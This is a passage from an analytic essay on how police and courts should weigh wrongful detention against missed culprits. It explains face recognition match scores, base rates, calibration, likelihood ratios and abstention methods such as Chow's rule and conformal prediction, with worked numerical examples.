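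Stevenson and Mayson's own calculation sets a stricter threshold than *a* / (*a* + *b*). They count the harm of detention even when the prediction is correct, because the state may not punish people before a conviction. Detaining someone then always does harm *a*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* × *b* is greater than *a*. Since a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, detaining someone for a month would only just be worthwhile even if they were certain to commit a serious assault in that time.

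Predictions are far less certain than that. In the highest risk group of one widely used tool, 2.5 percent of people were rearrested for a violent offense within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offense. By the survey's values, jailing them would do 40 times as much harm as it prevents. Rearrests understate crime because police don't solve every case, but even if the true rate were four times as high, the harm would still be ten times the benefit.

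The survey values also show roughly how the required probability changes with the coercive action. The table below uses the simpler rule, which counts no harm from acting against the right person. The harm of a robbery is set equal to that of three days in jail, and the harm of jail is proportional to its length. In the middle column, every missed suspect goes on to commit a robbery that acting would have prevented. In the last column, only one in ten does, because the others are found by other means or commit no further robbery.

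| Coercive action | Required probability if every miss leads to a robbery | Required probability if one miss in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning in the street, if as bad as an hour in jail | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Arrest and one day in jail | 0.250 | 0.769 |
| 30 days in jail | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 180 days in jail | 0.984 | 0.998 |

These numbers are illustrations, but the rows differ too much for one threshold to suit them all. A match that justifies a few questions may be far too weak to justify a month in jail. The threshold should also differ between the columns, because a miss does less harm when police have other ways to find a suspect. In that case, they should be more certain before they arrest anyone.

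Deportation needs a separate calculation. A miss means someone with no right to stay remains in the country, and the government can usually try again later. A false positive can separate a person from their family and home for years. If a false positive is 50 times as bad as a miss, officials need a probability of at least 0.980 that the person has no right to stay before they deport them.

Stevenson and Mayson discuss their survey's limits in *Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest article written with Bambauer and Roth. People may be poor at imagining jail or crime, and the questions leave out harm to families and neighborhoods. Bambauer and Roth (2021) had independently used the same method to ask whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the crimes. They found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant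 gender difference. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but neither survey supports treating a few days in jail as a minor inconvenience.

### Objections to weighing the errors

Some people hold that liberty before trial is a right, and that the state may not override a right just because the total benefit to others is greater. If both claims are true, it is a mistake even to ask how many missed suspects equal one wrongful detention. Baughman (2024) defends such a right in *Taming Dangerousness* and argues that legal commentators have made detention the default by concentrating on danger.

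A defender of the cost rule can accept the right and still need a number. Any arrest might be a mistake, so a right never to be wrongly arrested would forbid all arrests. The right has to be more limited, such as a right not to lose one's liberty without strong evidence, and someone must decide how strong that evidence must be.

But the objection does identify a serious problem. If *b* is large enough, the rule permits almost anything. If missing a bomber is 1,000 times as bad as jailing an innocent person, the required probability is about 0.001, and police could jail 1,000 innocent people to hold one bomber. Günther avoids this by counting only justice in the case at hand and leaving out social benefits such as deterrence, which keeps the required probability above one half. The law could also avoid it for long detention by setting a minimum probability that applies however bad a miss would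 be.

Laudan, by contrast, worries that courts give too little weight to the harm of letting guilty people go. A robber whom police or juries let go may rob someone else, and that victim is as innocent as a wrongly accused suspect. If both count equally, the required probability of guilt should be lower when a suspect is likely to do serious harm. According to Koppl, Laudan therefore proposes that juries convict "serial felons" on clear and convincing evidence.

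Koppl, an economist, grants that this follows from Kaplan's framework but rejects the proposal because a criminal record would count twice, first as evidence of guilt and then as a reason to require less evidence. Jurors who started out more than 70 percent sure of guilt because of the record could convict even if everything else pointed toward innocence. Police would also have more reason to blame unsolved crimes on people with records. Britain's main face gallery consists of people police have held before, so a lower standard for them would apply to everyone a search of it can identify.

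Koppl also thinks Laudan underestimates how often courts convict innocent people, which Laudan puts at about 3 percent for violent felonies. In an older British study, a second jury listened to real trials and reached its own verdict. The two juries disagreed in 7 of 28 cases, and one of them must have been wrong each time, so at least 7 of the 56 verdicts, or 12.5 percent, were wrong. Some or all of those errors may have been wrongful acquittals, so the study doesn't show that 3 percent is too low. But it is a reason not to trust verdicts too much.

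In cases of mistaken identity, a false positive does some of the same harm as a miss, including harm to the future victims Laudan counts. If police arrest the wrong man for a robbery, the robber is still free, and detectives who think they have solved the case will probably stop looking for him.

Detention may also prevent less crime than it appears to. The Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, cites a study of 421,850 cases in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade counties in its *Research roundup*. In that study, release had no detectable effect on new crime in the two years after the first bail hearing. One possible reason is that people in jail can lose their jobs and housing, which may make them more likely to offend once they get out.

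Another problem is that coercion often starts with a minor step. Asking someone for identification does little harm, so the rule allows it on weak evidence, but the questions can lead to an arrest and the arrest to months in jail. Killinger's detention began with a casino's software alert and a conversation. If officials consider only the immediate harm of each step, they overlook the total harm.

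The solution is to include the later steps in *a*. Suppose that questioning is as bad as an hour in jail, but one in every 100 people whom police question by mistake ends up in jail for 30 days. That adds an average of 0.3 days in jail to the harm of a mistaken stop, which makes it about eight times as bad. In the table's middle column, the required probability would rise from 0.014 to about 0.10. Police could also require new evidence at each step. A wrong match might still take ten minutes of someone's time, but it would be much less likely to lead to a month in jail.

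Even a well-chosen ratio may have little effect if officials have reasons to use another. Stevenson points out that judges who release someone who then commits a serious crime can face bad press and, in extreme cases, lose their jobs. When they jail someone who would have done no harm, nobody finds out, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. An official who treats a miss as five times as bad as a wrongful detention will detain people at a probability of about 0.17, whatever the official policy is.

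Mistaken identity is easier to prove than a mistaken prediction, and wrongly arrested people do sue. But lawsuits take years, and the officer who arrested Killinger has immunity for the arrest itself. These limits are a good reason not to let the person who signs the order choose the ratio. Mayson and Stevenson want legislators to specify what harm justifies detaining someone, how likely it must be, and over what period. A similar law for face matches could state how sure police must be of someone's identity before arresting them, and how much surer before keeping them in jail.

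### A system that gave wrongful detention almost no weight

In China's Xinjiang region, the authorities came close to setting *a* at zero. Police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that combined data from sources such as checkpoints, cameras and phones and listed people for officers to investigate. Its main targets were Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, leaked government documents about the platform and the region's internment camps. China's government called the documents fabricated.

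One of the documents covers a week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training," the official name for the camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

Another document ordered officers to investigate 40,557 users of the file-sharing app Zapya one by one, out of the more than 1.8 million people in the region who had used it. If officers could not eliminate suspicion, they were to send the person to "concentrated training."

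That instruction reversed the burden of proof. To detain someone, officers needed only a doubt they could not dismiss, not evidence that the person was dangerous. If a 1 percent chance of danger was enough to leave a doubt, the instruction implied that detaining 99 harmless people was no worse than missing one dangerous person.

More accurate software would have done little for the people on these lists. It might have lowered the estimated chance that a harmless shopkeeper was dangerous from 20 percent to 3 percent, but the rule would still have sent him to a camp. Officers had orders to review the cases individually, but their review could help only people who could dispel every suspicion.

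## What a match score says about the chance of being right

To apply a cost ratio, police need to know how likely they are to have the right person. Face recognition software usually gives them a match score instead, sometimes with a percent sign. People call this score "confidence", a word they also use for three other things.

| Measure | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| **Similarity score** | How alike two images look to the algorithm | 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
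| **Rank** | A person's place in the candidate list | First of 20 |
| **Calibrated probability** | The share of cases like this one in which the match is right | 70 of every 100 such matches are right |
| **Likelihood ratio** | How many times more probable the evidence is if this is the person sought than if it is not | 1,000 |

Only a calibrated probability can be used directly in the cost rule. A likelihood ratio has to be combined with the other evidence to give a probability. Converting a score or a rank into a probability requires further data.

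### The 93 percent in Dillon's case

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers send it, warns that similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities". The scores also have no common scale. Some developers use 0 to 1, and others use 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025).

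In *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST scientist Patrick Grother compares two algorithms' scores for the same pair of photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from the company Paravision scored the pair 0.41, and a 2014 algorithm from NEC scored it 0.56. The lower score is stronger evidence that the photographs show the same person, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score as high as 0.41 on Paravision's algorithm, while about one in 500 reach 0.56 on NEC's.

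The "93% match" Florida police cited in their warrant application for Robert Dillon was also a similarity score. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the search system uses algorithms from the company Idemia. In Grother's comparison, a 2024 Idemia algorithm gave the Lennon photographs a score of about 6,804. If the Florida system's algorithm uses a similar scale, somebody converted its score to a percentage before the sergeant saw it.

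To work out the chance that Dillon was the wrong man, the officer would have needed to know how often strangers score 93 or more, how many faces the software had searched, and how likely it was that the culprit was among them. The 93 percent score did not mean that this chance was 7 percent. If one pair of strangers in a million scores 93 or more, a database of 10 million faces contains about ten innocent people who would match that well.

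### What a rank leaves out

Grother points out that when police set the software to return a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, someone will top the list even if the culprit is not in the gallery.

A face recognition search can return a long list of candidates. The search that led Detroit police to arrest Porcha Woodruff returned 73, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of her lawsuit. In another Detroit case, a police employee testified that a search could return as many as 500.

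A rank also doesn't show how far apart the candidates' scores are. First place means little if the top two scores are 0.91 and 0.90, and more if they are 0.91 and 0.40. The right person can also rank first with a low score. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 percent of images, algorithms often ranked the right person first but gave scores too low to tell true matches from false ones. A threshold strict enough to keep strangers off the list would also have removed those correct matches.

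### Why most candidates can be wrong

Suppose police search a gallery of 10 million faces, with the threshold set so that one comparison in a million between strangers produces a false match. Each search then returns about ten wrong candidates. Suppose also that the culprit is in the gallery half the time, and that the software finds them in 95 percent of those cases. The expected number of right candidates per search is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so the share of candidates who are right is:

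0.475 / (0.475 + 10) = 0.045

In 1,000 searches, the software would return about 475 culprits and 10,000 innocent people. Even if the culprit were always in the gallery and the software never missed, only one candidate in eleven would be the culprit. Each search makes ten million comparisons, so even an error rate of one in a million produces about ten false matches per search.

The base rate, the share of true cases before anyone sees the output, explains the result. In this example, each person in the gallery starts with a one in 20 million chance of being the culprit. The table shows what happens when police change the gallery or use a better algorithm. All the figures are invented, and they assume throughout that the software finds 95 percent of the culprits who are in the gallery.

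| Search | Chance the culprit is in the gallery | Right candidates per search | Wrong candidates per search | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million faces | 50% | 0.475 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 of those faces, picked at random | 0.05% | 0.000475 | 0.01 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 people with some link to the crime | 10% | 0.095 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 10 million faces, one false match per 100 million comparisons | 50% | 0.475 | 0.1 | 83% |

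Shrinking the gallery at random doesn't make a match more likely to be right, because it removes culprits at the same rate as innocent people. A smaller gallery helps only if police have good reason to think the culprit is in it.

Evidence from before the search can make an even larger difference. Suppose a tip has given police a suspect who is 30 percent likely to be the thief, and they compare the probe image with his photograph alone. If his score clears the same threshold, the probability that he is the thief rises above 99.99 percent, because the software had one chance to match a stranger instead of ten million. This holds only if the tip was independent of his face. If a neighbor named him because he resembled the man in the footage, he is far more likely than a random stranger to match by mistake, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

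Evidence gathered after the search changes the probability in the same way. Suppose phone records place one of the ten or so candidates near the shop, and such records would place 90 percent of thieves there but only 1 percent of innocent lookalikes. The probability that this candidate is the thief rises from 4.5 to 81 percent. A cost ratio of ten to one requires 90.9 percent, so police still need more evidence before they arrest him.

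### What NIST's tests found about image quality and gallery size

NIST's one-to-many tests measure both kinds of error. Testers count how often the software fails to return a person who is in the gallery, and how often it returns anyone when the person searched for is not in the gallery.

With good pictures, the best algorithms do far better than the invented figures above. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's page restating its NIST results, describes a test with a gallery of 12 million police mugshots. The most accurate algorithm missed 0.12 percent of the people in the gallery, at a threshold where 0.3 percent of searches for people not in it returned a candidate. If the culprit is again in the gallery half the time, about 99 percent of that algorithm's candidates would be right. Accuracy is still improving on some tests. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that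 it came first on the 12-million-face test in NIST's latest results and has cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since 2025.

However, in a mugshot the person faces the camera in good light. Brendan Klare of ROC, another developer, reviewed harder tests in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (2025), at a NIST conference. He reported that several algorithms now rank the right person first about 95 percent of the time when the probe image is a profile view and the gallery holds 1.6 million people. They do much better than earlier algorithms but still fail in about one search in 20, whereas Neurotechnology's algorithm failed in only 0.13 percent of ordinary mugshot searches, with a much larger gallery. Shop cameras often produce worse pictures than those in either test.

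Grother also put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with difficult pictures of himself. The algorithms could find him from a full profile and from a face in shadow. Only one found him from another photograph, at rank 15, and none ranked him in the top 50 from yet another. The time between pictures also matters. In a test with 1.6 million border photographs, one algorithm missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose gallery picture dated from their early teens, ten years before the search.

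Grother shows that a bad picture can cause false matches as well as misses. When the face is just 32 pixels by 24, algorithms can give high scores to pictures of different people, and both kinds of error become more common as a head turns away from the camera. A threshold chosen on mugshots may therefore produce many more false matches when police use it on a poor still. If blur raises the false match rate from one in a billion to one in a million, a search of 10 million faces returns ten wrong candidates on average instead of 0.01.

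Gallery size has a simpler effect. If *f* is the chance that two strangers match and *N* is the number of people in the gallery, the chance that a search for an absent person returns somebody is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When this chance is small, it is roughly *N* × *f*, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false alarms. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the software wrongly flags about five of them. In the 10-million-face search the formula gives 0.99995, so almost every search for an absent culprit would return someone else. Operators can raise the threshold as the gallery grows, but the software then misses more people who are in the gallery. Some algorithms don't follow the formula, and their false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

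### Calibration and how to measure it

A system that states probabilities is calibrated if they agree with how often it turns out to be right. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *Y* be 1 if the match is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system is calibrated if, for every value *p* that it states:

P(*Y* = 1 | *q* = *p*) = *p*

To check this, testers need matches for which they know the truth. They group the matches by stated probability and plot the share that was right in each group against the average probability the system stated. The plot is a reliability diagram. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the system overstates its chance of being right. Here are invented results for 1,000 matches:

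| Stated probability | Matches | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of matches in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

This measure ignores the direction of the gap, so a system that understates every probability by 0.08 gets the same result as one that overstates every probability by 0.08. The two errors have very different consequences for arrests. At a cost ratio of ten to one, police would arrest all 500 people in the top row because the stated probability of 0.95 is above the required 0.909, and 75 of them would be innocent. A police force should therefore check closely for overstatement near the probability at which it makes arrests.

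Good calibration doesn't make a system useful, either. If software gave every candidate in the 10-million-face search a probability of 0.045, it would be perfectly calibrated, but police couldn't use those probabilities to decide which candidate to investigate first.

### Repairing calibration

Developers can often correct miscalibrated outputs without retraining the algorithm. They take a set of cases with known answers that they did not use for training, and learn from it how to convert the outputs into better probabilities. Three methods are common:

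- **Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−(*As* + *B*))), where *s* is the raw score. It has only two numbers to estimate, *A* and *B*, so it can work with little data, but it fits badly if the true relationship has another shape.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a staircase that can rise or stay level as the score rises, but never fall. It can follow almost any shape, though with few cases it may mistake chance variation for a real pattern.
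- **Temperature scaling** divides a neural network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A number above 1 makes an overconfident network's probabilities less extreme. The method suits networks that choose among fixed categories better than it suits face searches, which compare templates.

None of these methods makes the algorithm better at telling two people apart. Researchers have also tried to build face scores that people can read as probabilities from the start, as in *PIC-Score* (2022). Such a score still depends on an assumed base rate, which may be wrong for a particular search.

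### Why calibration fails in the field

All these corrections assume that new cases resemble the ones used to fit them. Police pictures may be worse, so that strangers get high scores more often than they did in the test. The base rate may also be lower. Suppose a certain score is 19 times as common among true pairs as among false ones. If half the pairs in the test set are true, a match with that score is right 95 percent of the time. If only one pair in ten is true in police work, a match with the same score is right 68 percent of the time, even with pictures of the same quality.

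A vendor's test results cannot establish that a probability is calibrated for a particular police force. The force would have to check the calibration on its own images, but it often doesn't know who they actually show. Convictions are an imperfect substitute, since a false match may have contributed to a conviction, and dropped cases may include both innocent people and culprits.

A system that is well calibrated overall can still be overconfident for some groups. Suppose a system gives 1,000 matches a probability of 0.92, and 920 of them are right. Of the 1,000, 800 concern people from a majority group, and 768 of those are right (96 percent). The other 200 concern people from a minority, and 152 of those are right (76 percent). If arresting an innocent person is treated as ten times as bad as failing to arrest the right one, police would arrest anyone whose match has a probability above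 about 0.91. They would therefore arrest all 1,000 people, and almost a quarter of those arrested from the minority would be innocent.

This could easily happen with faces, because false match rates differ by sex, age and region of birth. It could also happen if the system is right more often by day than by night. Testers can check for this by drawing a separate reliability diagram for each group. But each diagram then rests on fewer cases, and there may be very few for, say, older women filmed at night.

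### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists can report a match as a likelihood ratio, which doesn't require them to guess the base rate. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the two pictures show the same person, divided by its probability if they show different people. The odds that the suspect is the culprit are the odds before the match multiplied by this ratio.

In the 10-million-face search, a culprit in the gallery clears the threshold 95 percent of the time and a stranger does so once in a million comparisons. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.000001 = 950,000. Before the search, the odds that a given person in the gallery was the culprit were about 1 to 20 million. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives 0.0475 to 1, a probability of about 4.5 percent, as before.

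An expert could therefore testify truthfully that the match is 950,000 times more probable if the defendant is the thief than if he is not, even though the chance that he is the thief is under 5 percent. Jurors may well hear this as odds of 950,000 to one that he is guilty. Lawyers call that mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

The cost rule also works with likelihood ratios. At a cost ratio of ten to one, police should act only if the odds that they have the right person are above 10 after the match. For someone with no other connection to the crime, the match would need a likelihood ratio above 200 million. For the suspect who was already 30 percent likely to be the thief, a ratio of about 23 would be enough.

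*3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), which covers forensic uses of face images, describes the likelihood ratio as a transparent and testable way to weigh a face match. It adds that examiners may instead rate the evidence in words such as weak, medium or strong. Words are easier to follow, but people can misunderstand them in the same way, since a suspect can be more likely innocent than guilty even when the evidence is "strong".

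Many of the methods for turning scores into likelihood ratios come from voice comparison. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) explains that the statistical models behind voice recognition are too complex, and perhaps too inaccurate, to give reliable ratios directly. It instead treats the software's score as the evidence. The analyst collects pairs of recordings similar to those in the case, knowing which pairs come from the same speaker, and runs them through the software. The results show how much more often same-speaker pairs get a score like the one in the case than different-speaker pairs do.

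The same steps work for faces. If the case involves a blurry night-time still and a custody photograph, the analyst needs many pairs of that kind. If 400 of 10,000 same-person pairs score about 0.93, and 2 of 10,000 different-person pairs do, the likelihood ratio is 0.04 / 0.0002 = 200.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) points out that a calibrated likelihood ratio can be used with many different thresholds. This would suit police work, where the ratio of error costs is different for a few questions in the street than for a month in jail. NIST's 2012 speaker recognition test required developers to submit likelihood ratios instead of yes-or-no decisions, but its face recognition tests let developers choose their own scales. Requiring likelihood ratios for faces too would let police compare products on whether their scores are calibrated.

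### Limits of likelihood ratios for faces

The largest practical problem is getting enough data. In the example, the ratio of 200 depends on only two different-person pairs, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to about 1,650. Very large ratios need far more pairs, because the analyst has to measure how often a very rare event happens. Klare wants developers to test for false match rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million, and acknowledges that this takes a great deal of data even for ordinary photographs. Few laboratories are likely to have millions of night-time stills of identified people.

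The ratio also depends on who the "different people" are. A score that two strangers would almost never reach may be common between brothers, and photos of identical twins can match about as well as two photos of the same person. If the defense argues that the suspect's brother did it, a ratio based on strangers does not apply.

A similarity score also may not reflect how unusual a face is. When two pairs of pictures get the same score, a pair that shares a rare face shape is stronger evidence that both pictures show the same person than a pair that shares a common one. To account for this, the analyst needs to know how common the shared features are among the people who could have committed the crime.

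### What the operator's screen should show

The person who runs a search needs the information that the score leaves out, and so does everyone who later relies on the result. For a search like the one above, a useful screen might include the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| **Score without a percent sign** | Similarity 0.93, with the algorithm's name and version |
| **Expected false matches** | About 10 innocent people in this gallery would score above the threshold |
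| **Possible absence** | The person sought may not be in this gallery |
| **Other candidates** | 11 people cleared the threshold, and the top two scores are 0.93 and 0.92 |
| **Image quality** | Face partly in shadow and turned away, so false matches are more likely |
| **Age of the gallery picture** | Taken nine years ago, with a newer picture on file |
| **Probability** | Not available, because nobody has calibrated the system for images like this |

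The warning about newer pictures would address a weakness the ACLU describes in the systems used by Detroit and Michigan police, which returned old photographs without telling the operator that newer ones existed. If the image is very poor, the best response may be to refuse the search. Klare says flagging and rejecting such images is often the most one can hope for.

The screen should replace "not available" with a calibrated probability only if someone has tested that probability on similar images. It should then also state the base rate it assumes, so that a detective who has other evidence can adjust the probability. A detective with no other evidence should not be able to mistake 0.93 for the chance that the candidate is guilty.

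The ACLU argues that analysts who see the score may defer to it instead of judging the faces for themselves. To reduce this risk, the software could hide scores and ranks until the analyst has compared the pictures and recorded a conclusion.

The operator should include the same details when sending a detective the candidate's name, and any warrant application should include them too. A judge who reads only "93% match" has little reason to doubt it. If the application adds that about ten innocent people would have scored as high, the judge will probably ask what other evidence the police have.

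## When a system should decline to answer

A system abstains when it gives no answer because it is too uncertain, as when face recognition software refuses to search with a very poor image. Abstaining differs from returning no match. If a search with a good picture finds nobody, the culprit is probably not in the gallery, but if the software abstains because the face is too blurry, the detective has learned nothing about the culprit. When the screen shows "no results" in both cases, the detective can't tell which one occurred.

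### Three choices instead of two

The earlier cost rule gave police two choices, to act or to hold off. Abstention adds a third, which is to refer the case to a person who looks for more evidence. Let *a* be the cost of a false positive and *b* the cost of a miss, as before. Let *c* now stand for the cost of a referral, including the reviewer's time and any harm the delay does to the suspect. Assume for now that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. If *p* is the probability that this is the person sought, the expected costs are:

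- **Flag:** (1 − *p*) × *a*
- **Clear:** *p* × *b*
- **Refer:** *c*

The system should abstain and refer the case when *p*, the probability that a flag would be correct, is between *c*/*b* and 1 − *c*/*a*. Here *a* is the cost of a wrong flag, *b* is the cost of a wrong clearance, and *c* is the cost of a referral. When *p* is above 1 − *c*/*a*, flagging has a lower expected cost than referring, because (1 − *p*) × *a* is less than *c*. When *p* is below *c*/*b*, clearing has a lower expected cost than referring, because *p* × *b* is less than *c*.

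If a wrongful arrest is 10 times as bad as missing a culprit (*a* = 10, *b* = 1) and a referral is half as bad as a miss (*c* = 0.5), the system should flag matches with a probability above 0.95, clear those below 0.50 and refer the rest. Without referral, the cutoff was 0.909, so police would have arrested on a match with a probability of 0.93. Among 100 such matches, seven people would be innocent, which is as bad as 70 misses, whereas referring all 100 is as bad as 50. At a probability of 0.60, police would have let all 100 people go and missed 60 culprits, while referring them all is as bad as 50 misses.

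The middle band shrinks as referral gets more expensive. It vanishes when *c*/*b* reaches 1 − *c*/*a*, which happens when:

*c* = *ab* / (*a* + *b*)

At that cost, both cutoffs equal *a* / (*a* + *b*), the old single threshold. The table shows this for *a* = 10 and *b* = 1.

| Cost of a referral | Clear below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
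| 0.91 or more | 0.909 | 0.909 |

If a reviewer can establish who someone is with an hour of checking phone or work records, *c* is probably close to the value in the top row, and a system should almost never flag a person for arrest without a referral. If the suspect has to wait in a cell during the review, *c* is much higher.

This is a version of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. According to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025), Chow studied the trade-off between errors and refusals in papers from 1957 and 1970. When both kinds of error cost 1, the rule is symmetrical, and the system answers only if its preferred answer has a probability above 1 − *c*.

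Chow's rule is optimal only if *p* is accurate. A system that assigns 0.96 to matches that are right 85 percent of the time will flag all of them when it should refer them. Mao describes a 2016 argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that abstaining below a confidence cutoff is generally suboptimal for this reason. They proposed training a second function, a rejector, to decide when the first should abstain. A rejector could learn that matches from night-time stills are often wrong even when the software gives them high scores.

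### Trading coverage for accuracy

Selective prediction is the study of models that answer some cases and abstain on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases a model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. To draw a risk-coverage curve, a tester ranks the cases from most to least confident, then plots the error rate for the most confident 20 percent, the most confident 40 percent and so on. Here are invented results for 1,000 matches:

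| Coverage | Matches answered | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 60% | 600 | 22 | 3.7% |
| 80% | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% |

If the system declines to answer in the fifth of cases where it is least confident, it avoids 88 of the 150 errors. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the error rate in the cases it still answered would stay near 15 percent however often it declined.

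Two systems with nearly the same overall accuracy can need very different amounts of human work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit 750 cases from patient records and sent the least certain results to clinicians. On its own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Medical audits are very different from police work, but a buyer who compares two face search products on accuracy alone could also miss a difference in how much human review they need.

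El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the theory of this trade-off in 2010. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to already trained neural networks. The developer chooses a maximum error rate, and the method uses cases with known answers to find a confidence cutoff that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among answered cases below that maximum. Their 2019 system, SelectiveNet, built the decision to abstain into the network.

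An ordinary risk-coverage curve counts false positives and misses equally. For arrests, a tester should multiply each false positive by *a* and each miss by *b* before adding them up. Otherwise a system could seem to improve by abstaining on likely misses while still flagging innocent people.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into sets of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. For a system that judges whether two pictures show the same person, it works like this:

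1. A tester collects 99 pairs with known answers that the developer did not use for training.
2. For each pair, the tester subtracts the probability the system gave to the true answer from 1. A high result means that the system did badly on that pair.
3. The tester chooses an error level, α, of 10 percent and sorts the 99 results. The cutoff is the result in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10), the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
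4. For a new pair, the system keeps every answer for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.70.

If the system gives "same person" a probability of 0.80, it keeps that answer and drops "different people", whose score of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 is above the cutoff. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, it keeps both. It should then abstain, because it can't rule out either answer at this error level. With a lower cutoff, the set of answers it keeps can also be empty, which suggests an unusual case and is another reason to abstain.

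If the new pair comes from the same source as the 99 others, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the true answer. The proof requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrive doesn't affect their probabilities.

A guarantee that a system's set of possible answers will contain the truth 90 percent of the time is an average over everyone, so it can hide a much higher error rate for a small group. Suppose police have 1,000 matches, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If the system's sets contain the truth for 900 of the right matches and none of the wrong ones, it meets the guarantee but fails everyone who was wrongly matched.

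The class-conditional form, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, fixes this by using a separate cutoff for each true answer. The tester sets one cutoff from pairs that show the same person and another from pairs that show different people. The guarantee then holds within each class, so at most 10 percent of innocent people get a set that leaves out the truth.

Setting different error levels for the two classes is also one way to build the cost ratio into the system. A police force could allow an error level of 10 percent for culprits but only 0.1 percent for innocent people. To set the stricter cutoff, it would need at least 999 pairs of different people.

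### A benchmark with unequal costs

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compares these methods on 15 public datasets, none of them from policing. The datasets include credit card fraud, loan defaults, breast lesions, truck failures and oil spills, and the rare class makes up between 0.17 and 30 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The paper tests seven types of model on each dataset, with three calibration settings and ten random seeds, for a total of 3,150 runs.

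The prediction sets were meant to contain the correct answer 90 percent of the time. For the rare class, ordinary conformal prediction achieved this only 30.5 percent of the time on average, and less than 1 percent of the time with some models on the truck failures. The class-conditional form reached 92.2 percent, but it referred 38.3 percent of cases to a person, compared with 12.5 percent for the ordinary form.

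This result should carry over to police work, because a single cutoff for everyone mostly reflects the larger class, whatever the cases are about.

The evidence on costs is weaker. Singh and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 10 and the cost of a false positive at 1, but an arrest calls for the reverse. They report that with reviews costing 0.5 each, the cost-controlled version of their method cost 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a single cost-based threshold. But their summary table gives 0.021 for the cost-controlled version and 0.340 for the threshold, and it shows the cost-controlled version referring 71.9 percent of cases for review. At that rate, reviews at 0.5 each would add 0.36 per case, which is more than the threshold's total cost in the same table.

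Singh and colleagues also calculate that when a miss has a cost of 50, reviews remain worthwhile at a cost of up to 4.35 each. But they set the cost of a wrong flag at only 1, so flagging every doubtful case would have a lower cost than reviewing it at 4.35. The figure is probably so high because reviews were compared against a poor threshold, based on badly calibrated probabilities. An agency should use its own cases and costs to calculate whether referral is worthwhile.

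### Limiting harm or false positives directly

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, limits an average loss instead of how often a set leaves out the truth. The user defines the loss, which could be 10 for a wrongful flag, 1 for a wrongful clearance and 0 for a referral. The system has a setting that makes it more cautious, for example by widening the band in which it abstains. With *n* test cases and a maximum possible loss of *B*, the tester picks the least cautious setting at which:

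(total loss on the test cases + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

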